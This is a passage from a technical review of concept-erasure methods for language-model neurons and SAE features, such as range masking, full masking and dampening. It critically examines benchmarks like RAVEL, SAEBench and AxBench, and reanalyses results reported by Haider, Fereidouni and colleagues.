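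The most direct test of a model that people will use is to rate the text it writes. Suau and colleagues took 5,000 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts, had the model continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. They also used HONEST, which counts completions that contain words from a list of hurtful terms.

These ratings depend on the rater. A word list misses an insult phrased politely. Classifiers also disagree with one another. Suau and colleagues replaced Google's Perspective API with a public classifier, and the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a classifier rates gibberish as harmless, a model too damaged to write coherent text will appear harmless. A classifier can also rate gibberish as toxic. When Suau and colleagues zeroed more than about 2,000 neurons in MPT-7B, the measured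 toxicity began to rise together with perplexity.

A toxicity rating therefore needs a fluency rating beside it. Human raters can supply both if researchers ask for both. In a study by Suau and colleagues, annotators rated AURA's continuations about half as toxic as the original model's.

Generated text also reveals damage that a classification test cannot. Fereidouni and colleagues intervene only at the token where the model gives its label, which isolates the effect on one decision but means that errors cannot accumulate. In open-ended writing, the intervention acts on every token, and each odd word becomes part of the input for the words that follow.

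### What makes a comparison fair

Partly suppressing units changes the model less than fully masking them, so it should also do less damage. A fair comparison therefore uses settings at which both methods lower accuracy on the target concept equally. Suppose full masking of 400 units lowers accuracy by 80 points on the target concept and 40 on the auxiliary concepts, while range masking of the same units lowers it by 55 and 12. If full masking of only 200 units also lowers it by 55 and 12, range masking is no more precise than fully masking fewer units. If full masking can't lower target accuracy by 55 points without lowering auxiliary accuracy by 25, range masking is more precise.

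There are two ways to match methods. With equal dose, each method makes the same total change to the model. Counting units is not enough for this, because halving 200 units changes less than zeroing them. A better measure is the average distance between the layer's values before and after the intervention:

dose = average over texts of √((x₁′ − x₁)² + … + (x_d′ − x_d)²)

where d is the number of units in the layer. With equal removal, researchers adjust each method until it lowers the target by the same amount, and then compare the damage. Equal dose tests whether a method puts its changes in the right places. Equal removal answers the more practical question of what a given reduction costs.

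Researchers can avoid choosing one level of removal by running each method at several strengths and plotting removal against damage. A method is better on that test if it does less damage at every level of removal. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much of the concept must be removed. Suau and colleagues plot toxicity against perplexity for MPT-7B, varying both the number of neurons and the dampening factor. Haider and colleagues plot accuracy in GPT-2 against the share of neurons masked, which compares range masking and full masking at equal numbers of neurons but not at equal removal. Methods with more settings have more chances of a lucky result, so the final test should use different texts from those used to choose the settings.

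Suppressing random units shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Suau and colleagues dampened five randomly chosen sets of neurons in MPT-7B and found that perplexity rose while toxicity hardly changed. The drop in toxicity from dampening the neurons their method selected was therefore specific to those neurons. The random units should have similar average activation to the selected ones, so that zeroing moves both sets equally far from their usual values.

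As another control for range masking, a researcher could zero each chosen unit as often as range masking does, but at random moments. If this spares the auxiliary concepts just as well, the benefit comes from zeroing the units less often rather than from the range.

The measured damage also depends on which auxiliary concepts are tested. Erasing "sports" without harming a related concept like "health" is harder than erasing it without harming "chemistry", so a test with only distant concepts makes even imprecise methods look precise.

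Finally, results from a single run can be misleading. Fereidouni and colleagues report one run per experiment and say that repeating some experiments gave identical results. They had fixed the random seed, and the identical results suggest that nothing relevant varied between the runs. A more informative repeat would use different texts to estimate the activations, different prompts or a newly trained SAE.

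### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around closely related facts. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. For the 3,552 cities, these are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. A city's country determines its continent, while its time zone makes the country easier to guess without determining it. Latitude and longitude take the same kind of answer.

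The test replaces the units' values instead of suppressing them. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and sets the units thought to represent the continent to the values they take when the model processes text about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The researcher then makes the same replacement for the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. As in resampling ablation, the new values come from a real text. The benchmark holds back some entities and sentence templates so that a method can't succeed by memorising examples.

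*RAVEL* defines three scores:

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes to the new entity's value
Iso = share of prompts about other attributes whose answer stays the same, averaged over the attributes
Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A method that changes nothing (Cause 0, Iso 1) and one that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect (Cause 1, Iso 0) both get a Disentangle score of 0.5. If L = 1 − Iso is the damage, then Disentangle = (1 + Cause − L) / 2, which is the difference score on another scale. It has the same weakness, so Cause and Iso both need reporting. But a model that answers everything wrongly scores 0 on *RAVEL*, because Cause requires a specific new answer, which a broken model will not give.

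*RAVEL* counts some sensible inferences as damage. If an edit changes a model's answer for Paris's country to Japan, and its answer for the continent then changes to Asia, Iso treats the second change as an error. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable inside a model, in which case no method can reach a perfect score.

### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight tests for comparing SAEs, including a version of *RAVEL*. One of the new tests, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), closely resembles the erasure experiments above. Researchers train a probe for each concept, find the SAE features that matter most to one probe, set them to zero, and measure the accuracy of all the probes:

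TPP = average drop for the concept's own probe − average drop for the other probes

TPP is calculated like ΔAcc, but with probes in place of the model's answers. The probes read the rebuilt activations directly, without running the rest of the model. This makes the test fast, but it means that TPP measures what a layer still contains, not what the model would do. Karvonen and colleagues repeat the test with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 features set to zero. A related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a probe that has learned to rely on gender when predicting profession. It measures how far zeroing the gender features restores the probe's accuracy on profession.

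The unlearning test runs the whole model. It selects features that are active more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia and sets them to negative values whenever they become active, which is a stronger intervention than full masking. In a good result, accuracy is low on WMDP-bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, and unchanged on categories of MMLU. The choice of categories affects the result because accuracy on history is easier to preserve than accuracy on ordinary biology.

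An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so attaching one changes the model before anyone suppresses a feature. For TPP and SCR, Karvonen and colleagues calculate the reconstruction error and add it back after the intervention, so that only the chosen features differ. A perplexity increase for an SAE intervention is hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether their baseline includes the SAE.

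Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of *SAEBench*'s measures, having helped to create the benchmark. He ran each of them five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, two single-run scores must differ by about

2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with 50 features, the mean score was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083, so a single comparison tells a researcher almost nothing. The Disentangle score of *RAVEL* was much steadier, with a mean of 0.706 and a required difference of 0.004, although its Cause part needed 0.075.

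Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. The quality of the SAE had a rank correlation of −0.03 with TPP using 10 features and −0.64 with SCR using 500 features, so better SAEs tended to score worse on SCR. He advises researchers to stop using both tests. His evidence concerns rankings of SAEs, and a test that ranks SAEs badly might still rank interventions on one SAE correctly, although the noise would affect both uses. He did not audit the unlearning test. *CE-Bench* (2025), a newer benchmark, does not fill the gap because it measures how interpretable SAE features are.

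### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering, in which researchers push a model towards a concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

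Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0, so success on two questions can't make up for failure on the third. The harmonic mean would therefore suit suppression better than a difference score does. If C measured the absence of the concept, an intervention would score 0 overall if it left the concept fully present (C = 0) or reduced the model to gibberish (F = 0). The instructions would need to be chosen carefully, because a model without the concept of sport can't follow a request for a match report, and its I score would fall even if the erasure were perfect.

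*AxBench*, still in use in 2026, originally found that simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly disputes this, finding that SAEs come close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. A low score on *AxBench* can therefore come from a poor choice of units, even if the method of changing them is sound.

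## Evidence from activation statistics: do concepts occupy separate ranges?

The range rules work only if a unit takes different values for different concepts, which researchers can check from recorded activations without changing the model. Haider and colleagues did this and concluded that a neuron's activations on texts of one concept roughly follow a normal distribution, and that the distributions for different concepts overlap little. They call the overlap "minimal" in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. Their data support the claim about normal distributions much better than the claim about overlap.

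### The shape of the distributions

Haider and colleagues tested the shape on five datasets: AG News, DBpedia, a set of short messages labelled with six emotions, and two sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each neuron they collected the activations on one concept and computed three statistics. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the observed distribution and a normal one:

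D = max |F(x) − Φ(x)|

F(x) is the share of the neuron's activations at or below x, after rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(x) is the same share for a normal distribution. A neuron passed if D was at most 0.1.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 91% of neurons passed on DBpedia and over 99.8% on each of the other datasets. Average skewness was within 0.01 of zero throughout, and average kurtosis ranged from 3.16 on the emotions dataset to 3.99 on DBpedia. GPT-2 gave similar results, with pass rates between 94% and 100%.

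The 10% tolerance is generous. With 2,000 texts per concept, a conventional test at the 5% level would reject normality once D exceeded about 0.02. Haider and colleagues reasonably consider such a test too strict for real data, but their own test accepts some distributions that are far from normal. A flat distribution passes, with a D of 0.057. A neuron whose activations form two equal clusters four standard deviations apart also passes, with a D of 0.099, although Haider and colleagues write that disconnected clusters would show up in their statistics. Kurtosis would reveal both shapes, since it is 1.8 for the flat distribution and 1.7 for the two clusters. The reported averages are all above 3, so such neurons are probably uncommon. Average skewness is less informative because left and right skews cancel out.

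Range masking hardly depends on normality. At least 84% of any distribution lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean, and a bell-shaped one with a kurtosis of 4 has about 98% of its values there. APP works with estimated densities of any shape. Both methods require the concepts' activations to lie far apart, and normality is not evidence that they do. A neuron whose activations are unrelated to the concepts can have the same normal distribution for each of them and pass every normality test.

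### How much the concepts overlap

To measure overlap directly, Haider and colleagues compared each neuron's activations on every pair of concepts in a dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in each band of overlap. These percentages must count each neuron separately for each pair, because AG News has only six pairs, too few to produce a figure like 52.3%.

| Model | Dataset | Under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
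|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBpedia | 85.9 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1 | 17.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| BERT | AG News | 52.3 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 66.7 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 22.9 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBpedia | 26.8 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4.4 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 41.7 |
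| Llama-3.2-3B | AG News | 17.9 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 28.1 |

"Limited overlap" is a fair description of BERT on DBpedia but a poor one of Llama on emotions, where comparisons with more than 75% overlap outnumber those with less than 25% by ten to one. BERT separates the concepts best on all three datasets, and Llama separates them worst. BERT and GPT-2 were fine-tuned on these labels, whereas Llama was given only a few examples in its prompt. Much of the separation may therefore come from training on the categories being tested.

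Even the lowest band of overlap is less favourable to range masking than it seems. Haider and colleagues derive overlap from AUROC but don't give a formula. If they mean the area shared by two equal normal curves, an overlap of 25% puts the means 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the target's range would contain 58% of the other concept's activations. If they rescale AUROC as AURA does, the means are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the range would contain 81%. To keep 90% of the other concept's activations outside the range, the means would have to be about 3.8 standard deviations apart, with the curves sharing only 6% of their area.

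When Haider and colleagues pooled all their data for Llama, 43.4% of comparisons had less than 25% overlap, a larger share than on any of the three datasets alone. Pooling probably adds pairs such as an emotion and a news topic, which differ in prompt and kind of text as well as in concept.

Haider and colleagues' claim is about the neurons that rank highest for a concept, whose activation ranges may overlap less than the table suggests. Plots of six Llama neurons on AG News are consistent with this. The curves are distinct for the two top-ranked neurons, overlap more for the middle two, and overlap most for the bottom two. But six neurons are a small sample, and ranking by mean activation doesn't select for separation. Haider and colleagues list partial overlap as a limitation and accept that ranges can't fully separate the concepts.

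They also checked whether the meaning of texts changes along a neuron's range. For selected Llama neurons, they took texts from the bottom, middle and top of a concept's range and used Gemini Pro, a language model, to identify common themes. In one neuron's range for science and technology, texts near the middle included stories about microchips, and texts near the top included stories with a business side, such as subscription prices for wireless internet. The prompt gave Gemini Pro the class labels and the part of the range each text came from, so the themes it identified may reflect that information. One text offered as evidence that a business neuron's range extends into world news and sport is a business story about the handbag maker Coach joining the S&P 500.

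### Separation appears in the later layers

In the first three of GPT-2's 12 layers, 79%, 95% and 99% of neurons respectively passed the normality test on AG News, but in the plots for these layers the curves for the four kinds of news largely coincide. The curves become distinct around layers 5 and 6 and move further apart towards the last layer. The plots show only six neurons per layer, so this pattern is less certain than the pass rates, but it fits the common view that early layers represent simpler features of a text than its topic.

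Separation may also grow with depth because later layers encode the predicted label. Haider and colleagues recorded the activations of GPT-2 and Llama at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives the label. They had fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict only the label, which was always a single token. A late neuron that takes a distinctive value on sports stories may therefore be tracking the next word, "sports", more than the content of the story. Suppressing its range could stop the model from giving the label but leave it able to write about football.

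The choice of texts may also exaggerate the separation in Llama. Haider and colleagues kept only texts that the model had classified correctly, 2,000 per class. This leaves out the ambiguous texts, whose activations are the most likely to fall between the concepts.

### Units that rank high for several concepts

A simpler measure of entanglement is the share of top-ranked units that the concepts have in common. Besides the 38% for parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, Fereidouni and colleagues report that all 14 DBpedia concepts shared nearly 9% of top-ranked neurons. They repeated the count with a different rule for selecting units. With the strictest cut-off under that rule, the shared portion on DBpedia was 11.6% in the ordinary model, 1.1% in the smaller SAE and 0.9% in the larger one. For types of named entity, such as people and places, it was 24.2%, 4.5% and 0.6%.

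These percentages depend on the number of concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues divide the number of units that appear on every concept's list by the number that appear on any list, so a unit on 13 of DBpedia's 14 lists counts as unshared. DBpedia's concepts may therefore be no less entangled than parts of speech, even though their percentage is lower.

Knowing that concepts share a unit also doesn't tell us whether they occupy separate ranges within it. Haider and colleagues plot two GPT-2 neurons that are in the top 5% for all four kinds of news. The four curves are partly separate in neuron 480 but coincide in neuron 675. A count of shared units includes both neurons, although a rule based on activation ranges could be useful only for neuron 480.

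### The separability score

Fereidouni and colleagues designed a score to capture this difference. It begins with the densities that APP also uses, f₁(x) to f_k(x) for k concepts. The average of these densities is the distribution the unit would have if all concepts were equally common:

M(x) = (f₁(x) + … + f_k(x)) / k

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(f) = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

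The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

JSD = H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(f_k)) / k

If all the concepts have the same distribution, mixing them adds no spread and the divergence is 0. If their distributions don't overlap at all, it reaches its maximum, log₂ k. It equals the information, in bits, that one activation gives about which concept the text carries. Fereidouni and colleagues divide by the maximum and take the square root, which gives a distance between 0 and 1:

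D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

A layer's separability score S is the average of D over its units.

To see what the numbers mean for range masking, take a unit with two concepts whose activations follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations:

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Shared area | D | Other concept's activations inside the target's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.40 | 93% |
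| 2 | 32% | 0.70 | 69% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.87 | 31% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.96 | 7% |

Fereidouni and colleagues found these scores for Gemma-2-2B and two of its SAEs:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| AG News | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
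| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Sparser SAEs scored higher than less sparse ones of the same size. On DBpedia, 16,000-feature SAEs scored 0.543 with 285 features active at a time and 0.621 with 116. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored between 0.291 and 0.436 without an SAE and between 0.597 and 0.718 with one.

The ordinary models' scores are low. With two concepts, a D of about 0.4 means the target's range contains 93% of the other concept's activations. The square root in D also makes small amounts of information look larger. On DBpedia, a unit with a D of 0.405 supplies 0.62 of the 3.81 bits needed to identify one of 14 concepts, and a unit with a D of 0.680 supplies 1.76 bits.

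D is highest for units that distinguish all the concepts from one another, but erasing one concept only requires units that distinguish it from the rest. Suppose a unit identifies one of DBpedia's 14 subjects perfectly and responds identically to the other 13. Range masking could use this unit to remove that subject with almost no damage, yet the unit's D would be only 0.31, below the ordinary model's average. With the four concepts of AG News, the same kind of unit would have a D of 0.64.

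Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 as a special case when all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. This favours SAEs. An SAE feature that is active on only one subject meets the condition, but an equally selective ordinary neuron almost never does, because it has a value on every text. Rarely active features may raise the SAE scores further, because two small samples from the same distribution usually differ more than two large ones. Both effects would be strongest in large, sparse SAEs, which have the highest scores. SAEs probably do separate concepts better, as the smaller overlap in top-ranked units also suggests, but the score may exaggerate the difference.

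### Does separability predict precise erasure?

Fereidouni and colleagues tested the score S against ΔAcc, their difference score for accuracy. They had 35 data points, from two ordinary models and five SAEs, each on five datasets. The correlation between S and ΔAcc was 0.771 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.657 for full masking. Among the partial methods, it ranged from 0.702 for range masking to 0.765 for AURA. They conclude that full masking can't exploit the separation between concepts the way partial suppression does.

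The pooled correlations are weak support for this conclusion. SAEs have higher separability scores than ordinary models, and partial erasure is usually more precise in them, so the two groups alone would produce a positive correlation even if separability had no effect. Recalculating from the published figures for each group gives a different picture:

| Points | Partial methods | Full masking |
|---|---|---|
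| All 35 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 10 from ordinary models | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 25 from SAEs | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Among the SAEs, separability is more closely related to the precision of full masking than to that of partial suppression. This is plausible if a feature that separates the concepts well is often strongly active on one of them and weakly active on the others. Setting that feature to zero then removes little activation from the other concepts, so suppressing it only within a certain range would preserve little more.

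Differences between datasets also affect the correlation. The SAE for the DeepSeek model had a separability of 0.643 on emotions, but the average ΔAcc of the partial methods was only 0.09. Every method lowered accuracy on the target by 0.098, so the model apparently had no more accuracy to lose. Comparing SAEs on the same dataset avoids this problem. On DBpedia, the four Gemma SAEs rank in the same order by separability and by average ΔAcc for partial methods, but on parts of speech, the least separable of the four, at 0.425, has the highest ΔAcc.

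The 35 points aren't independent either, because they share models, test texts and, in part, SAE designs, so the reported significance level (p < 0.001) overstates the evidence. Even if the points were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.657 would be about 0.42 to 0.81, which includes 0.771. A stronger test would vary separability within one model and dataset, for example by suppressing well-separated units in one run and equally active but poorly separated units in another.

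### Causation, ordinary text and combinations of units

Separate ranges show that a unit carries information about a concept, but not that the model uses that information. For example, Morcos and colleagues found units in image classifiers that were selective for particular classes but unimportant to the network's performance.

A unit's effect may also be spread unevenly over its activation values. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that its lower activations often come from very different inputs. This supports looking at a neuron's whole range instead of only its peaks. But they also describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which fits less well with giving each concept its own range. In a sum, an activation of 5 could come from one concept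 strongly present or from two others weakly present. Datasets that give every text exactly one label can't distinguish these cases.

Haider and colleagues measured the ranges for GPT-2 and Llama at a single token in a classification prompt, but a model that writes an essay produces a new activation at every token, mostly on text with no label. The more often those activations fall into the "sports" range by accident, the more damage range masking does. Researchers could measure how often this happens without needing labels.

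Finally, a concept may be easy to detect in a combination of units but almost undetectable in each one alone. Suppose two units share the same random variation, with a standard deviation of 5, and the concept adds 1 to the first unit only. The first unit's means with and without the concept are then only 0.2 standard deviations apart, so its range is useless for detecting the concept, but subtracting the second unit from the first identifies it every time. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, 2025) found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, were significantly more interpretable than single neurons and also strongly affected what the network did.

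Units that each separate two concepts weakly can also separate them well together. If 100 independent units each separate the concepts by half a standard deviation, their standardised sum separates them by five standard deviations. The heavy overlap between concepts in the activations of individual Llama neurons is therefore compatible with a layer that distinguishes the concepts almost perfectly.

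## Erasure experiments on labelled text: ordinary neurons

If overlap between concepts determines how well range masking works, it should work best in BERT, less well in GPT-2 and worst in Llama. Haider and colleagues compared it with full masking on all three models, erasing one label at a time. In each model, they ranked the neurons in one layer by activation and changed half of them (30% in Llama), only at a single token. In BERT this is the special token whose vector the classifier reads, and in the other two it is the last token before the label. They call the layer "penultimate". They are apparently counting the output layer as the last, since they justify their choice with a test in which the last of GPT-2's 12 transformer layers gave the best results.

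### Full masking against range masking

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the labels of each dataset. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

| Model | Dataset | Full masking: target | Full masking: other labels | Range masking: target | Range masking: other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | 27.1 | −1.2 | 26.1 | −1.3 |
| BERT | Emotions | 29.1 | −1.3 | 27.9 | −1.4 |
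| BERT | DBpedia | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 73.5 | 10.3 | 73.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama | AG News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama | Emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama | DBpedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Range masking works best for GPT-2 on DBpedia. It removes almost as much of the target as full masking does, and the loss on the other 13 labels falls from 15.4 points to 1.5. Because removal is nearly equal, weaker erasure can't explain the smaller loss.

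Range masking reduces the loss on other labels by more points on Llama than on GPT-2, but the remaining loss is much larger on Llama. On DBpedia, Llama's loss falls from 91.2 to 66.3 points, so the model still gets two thirds of the texts with other labels wrong. Haider and colleagues write in their introduction that range masking reduces interference by up to 25 points, and by 14 on Llama, but their results show a reduction of 25 on Llama and 14 on GPT-2. On AG News and DBpedia, the test includes only texts that Llama had labelled correctly before masking, so its losses also equal the share of changed answers, the stricter measure of damage.

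On BERT, neither method reduces accuracy on the other labels, but neither erases the target. After range masking, BERT still correctly labels 69% of the texts in an AG News category and nearly 98% of those in a DBpedia category. The methods differ only in confidence. On emotions, both lower confidence in the target by about 0.63, but full masking lowers confidence in the other emotions by 0.27, compared with 0.07 for range masking. Haider and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 loses more than BERT because training on next-word prediction leaves it with less redundancy. The output format may also contribute, because BERT's classifier only has to rank the right label above a few others, whereas GPT-2 has to rank it above the rest of its vocabulary.

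Full masking did better in some cases, which the averages don't show. When Haider and colleagues erased the fourth AG News category (science and technology) from GPT-2, full masking reduced performance by 94 points on the target and 2 on the other categories. Range masking reduced it by 89 and 8, and lowered confidence in the other categories by 0.51, compared with 0.04 for full masking. For one of DBpedia's 14 subjects, full masking again removed more of the target and did less damage. One possible reason is that range masking zeroes a different set of neurons in each text, which can produce combinations of values that the output layer has never received, whereas full masking removes the same neurons every time. But full masking's damage in GPT-2 varied more across the 14 subjects, from 0.3 to 39.3 points, compared with 0.2 to 4.2 for range masking.

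For emotions, the trimmed mean excludes the label whose erasure did the most harm. Erasing that emotion from GPT-2 lowered performance on the other emotions by 30 points under full masking and 28 under range masking. Including it raises the average loss from 10.3 to 12.0 points under full masking and from 4.4 to 7.6 under range masking.

Range masking loses nearly all its advantage over full masking when there are only two labels. On the two sets of film reviews, Llama's accuracy on the other label was only 1 to 2 points higher with range masking than with full masking. GPT-2 usually became slightly more accurate on the other label under both methods, because a model that stops answering "positive" answers "negative" more often.

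The Llama figures are also less stable than their three decimal places imply. Haider and colleagues repeated one setting from the table above when they compared ways of ranking neurons. They fully masked 30% of Llama's neurons, ranked by activation, on the emotions dataset, and the other emotions lost 51 points instead of 70. They don't explain the difference, which is larger than the 10 points that range masking saved on that dataset. The ranking method also had a large effect. Llama lost 75 points on the target emotion and 75 on the others when neurons were ranked by differences between means, but only 18 and 17 when they were ranked by probe weights. Only ranking by activation caused a noticeably larger loss on the target than on the other emotions.

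### Perplexity and general knowledge

On Wikipedia text, Llama's perplexity was 7.0 before any intervention. Full masking raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8 (an increase of 66% to 82%), depending on the dataset whose labels Haider and colleagues were erasing. Range masking raised it only to between 7.9 and 8.1 (an increase of 13% to 15%).

The model can lose many of its other concepts despite these small increases in perplexity. On DBpedia, range masking ruined two thirds of the other labels while perplexity rose by 13%. Classification prompts with other labels have the same format and end point as the prompts that gave the ranges, so their activations often fall inside the target's range. The tokens of a Wikipedia article are much more varied, so their activations probably fall inside it less often. Range masking may therefore do little damage on ordinary text largely because it changes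 few activations there. This is useful in a model that people will use, but it is not evidence that the method separates one concept from another.

MMLU accuracy was 53% before masking, between 51% and 53% after full masking, and between 53% and 54% after range masking. Haider and colleagues count small increases as improvements, but the differences are probably noise. Every change they list for individual labels is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions. On a test that size, a score near 53% would have a sampling error of about 3.5 points, as large as the biggest improvement in their tests of dampening.

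### Replacing or dampening instead of zeroing

Haider and colleagues repeated the DBpedia experiment on Llama with other replacement values. They tested most of these values in two ways, applying them everywhere or only inside the target's range. The table shows plain averages over the 14 subjects, so the figures for zeroing differ slightly from those above.

| New value | Applied to | Loss on target | Loss on other labels | Rise in perplexity |
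|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | all values | 98 | 90 | 5.2 |
| Zero | values in the range | 98 | 66 | 0.9 |
| Wikipedia mean | all values | 94 | 63 | 7.9 |
| Wikipedia mean | values in the range | 94 | 41 | 0.5 |
| Constant dampening | all values | 71 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Constant dampening | values in the range | 70 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening | values in the range | 69 | 19 | 0.5 |

The new value matters about as much as the range. Setting the chosen neurons to their Wikipedia mean on every input, with no range, lowered the other labels' scores by 63 points, slightly less than zeroing inside the range did. On AG News the same treatment removed more of the target than range masking with zeros (98 points against 94) and did less damage to the other categories (38 against 48). But it raised perplexity by more than 20, so it did not preserve fluency. Combining the mean with the range gave the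 best result among the methods that removed nearly all of the target.

All three kinds of dampening lowered the target's score by about 70 points, so their effects on the other labels can be compared directly. Constant dampening of every value lowered the other labels' scores by 32 points, constant dampening within the range by 23, and adaptive dampening by 19. Precision improved at each step, although the last improvement was small.

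Haider and colleagues call adaptive dampening the best of all their methods. But it does less damage than zeroing or mean replacement in large part because it suppresses neurons less strongly. It left the model able to recognise 31% of target texts on average, and about 76% for two of the 14 subjects. The strength of constant dampening is uncertain because Haider and colleagues give the factor as 0.5 in their text and as 0.125 above their results.

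### How wide a range, and how many neurons

A separate test on GPT-2 and AG News shows what a wider range buys. Haider and colleagues varied the distance from the mean at which the range ends and recorded the accuracy that remained:

| Range ends at (standard deviations) | Accuracy on target | Accuracy on other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| 1.5 | 68.3% | 93.4% |
| 2.4 | 61.3% | 93.1% |
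| 3.0 | 59.7% | 92.3% |
| 4.5 | 59.7% | 88.0% |

Widening the range up to 2.4 standard deviations removes much more of the target than of anything else. Widening it beyond 3.0 removes nothing more from the target and only adds damage elsewhere. Range masking approaches full masking as the range widens, so the last rows allow an approximate comparison of the two methods at equal removal. The narrower range keeps accuracy on the other categories about 4 to 5 points higher. Even with the widest range, accuracy on the target stays at 60%, compared with about 10% in the main experiment on the same model and dataset, so this test must have used a milder setting, perhaps fewer neurons.

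The number of neurons masked affects full masking more than range masking. In GPT-2, accuracy collapsed once Haider and colleagues fully masked more than about half the neurons in the layer, but it declined smoothly under range masking, even when they included every neuron. Some collapse is unavoidable under full masking, because a layer with every neuron at zero carries no information about the text at that token, so the model gives the same answer every time. Range masking leaves values outside the target concept's range unchanged, and these still distinguish the other concepts.

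This makes range masking safer for a researcher who doesn't know how many neurons to choose, but it doesn't show that range masking beats fully masking a well-chosen number of neurons. With 20% of the neurons in GPT-2's last layer masked, the target emotion lost 57 points under both methods, and the other emotions lost 6 points under full masking and 5 under range masking. With 50% masked, the target lost 73 points under full masking and 74 under range masking, but the others lost 12 and 8 respectively, so range masking becomes useful when erasure requires many neurons.

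Masking a narrower range over more neurons may work even better. On AG News, Haider and colleagues also applied range masking to all the neurons in one layer of Llama, with a range of only one standard deviation on either side of the mean. The target category lost 93 points, almost the same as in the main experiment, but the other categories lost 30 points instead of 48.

Haider and colleagues compared this version with steering, which shifts the whole activation vector away from the concept. Steering failed on one category, lowering its accuracy by only 3 points. On two others it was much more precise than range masking. It lowered accuracy by 98 points on each and by 1 and 3 points elsewhere, while range masking lowered accuracy by 98 and 89 points on the two targets and by 34 and 39 elsewhere. When they computed the shift from the last token only, steering lowered accuracy by at least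 94 points on every target category and by an average of 24 points on the others. Restricting that shift to neurons inside the target's range left the damage to other categories about the same, at 26 points, but cut the average rise in perplexity from 4.1 to 1.3.

They also tried removing the direction between the concepts' means from the vector entirely. This destroyed performance on the other categories and raised perplexity by roughly 900 to 1,070. Such severe damage from deleting one direction in one layer may be due more to how they computed the direction than to the method itself.

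### Single-word concepts

Range masking did best on Llama when the concept was the next word or symbol. Haider and colleagues collected 500 passages for each of several pronouns, punctuation marks, brackets and verb forms, and cut each passage off just before that word or symbol. They used 400 passages from each set to rank the neurons and find the ranges, and the other 100 to test whether the model still predicted the word or symbol. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in points.

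| Group | Full masking: target | Full masking: others | Range masking: target | Range masking: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 73 | 24 | 73 | 6 |
| Sentence-ending punctuation | 72 | 46 | 66 | 14 |
| Opening brackets | 70 | 24 | 68 | 8 |
| Verb forms | 66 | 27 | 70 | 2 |

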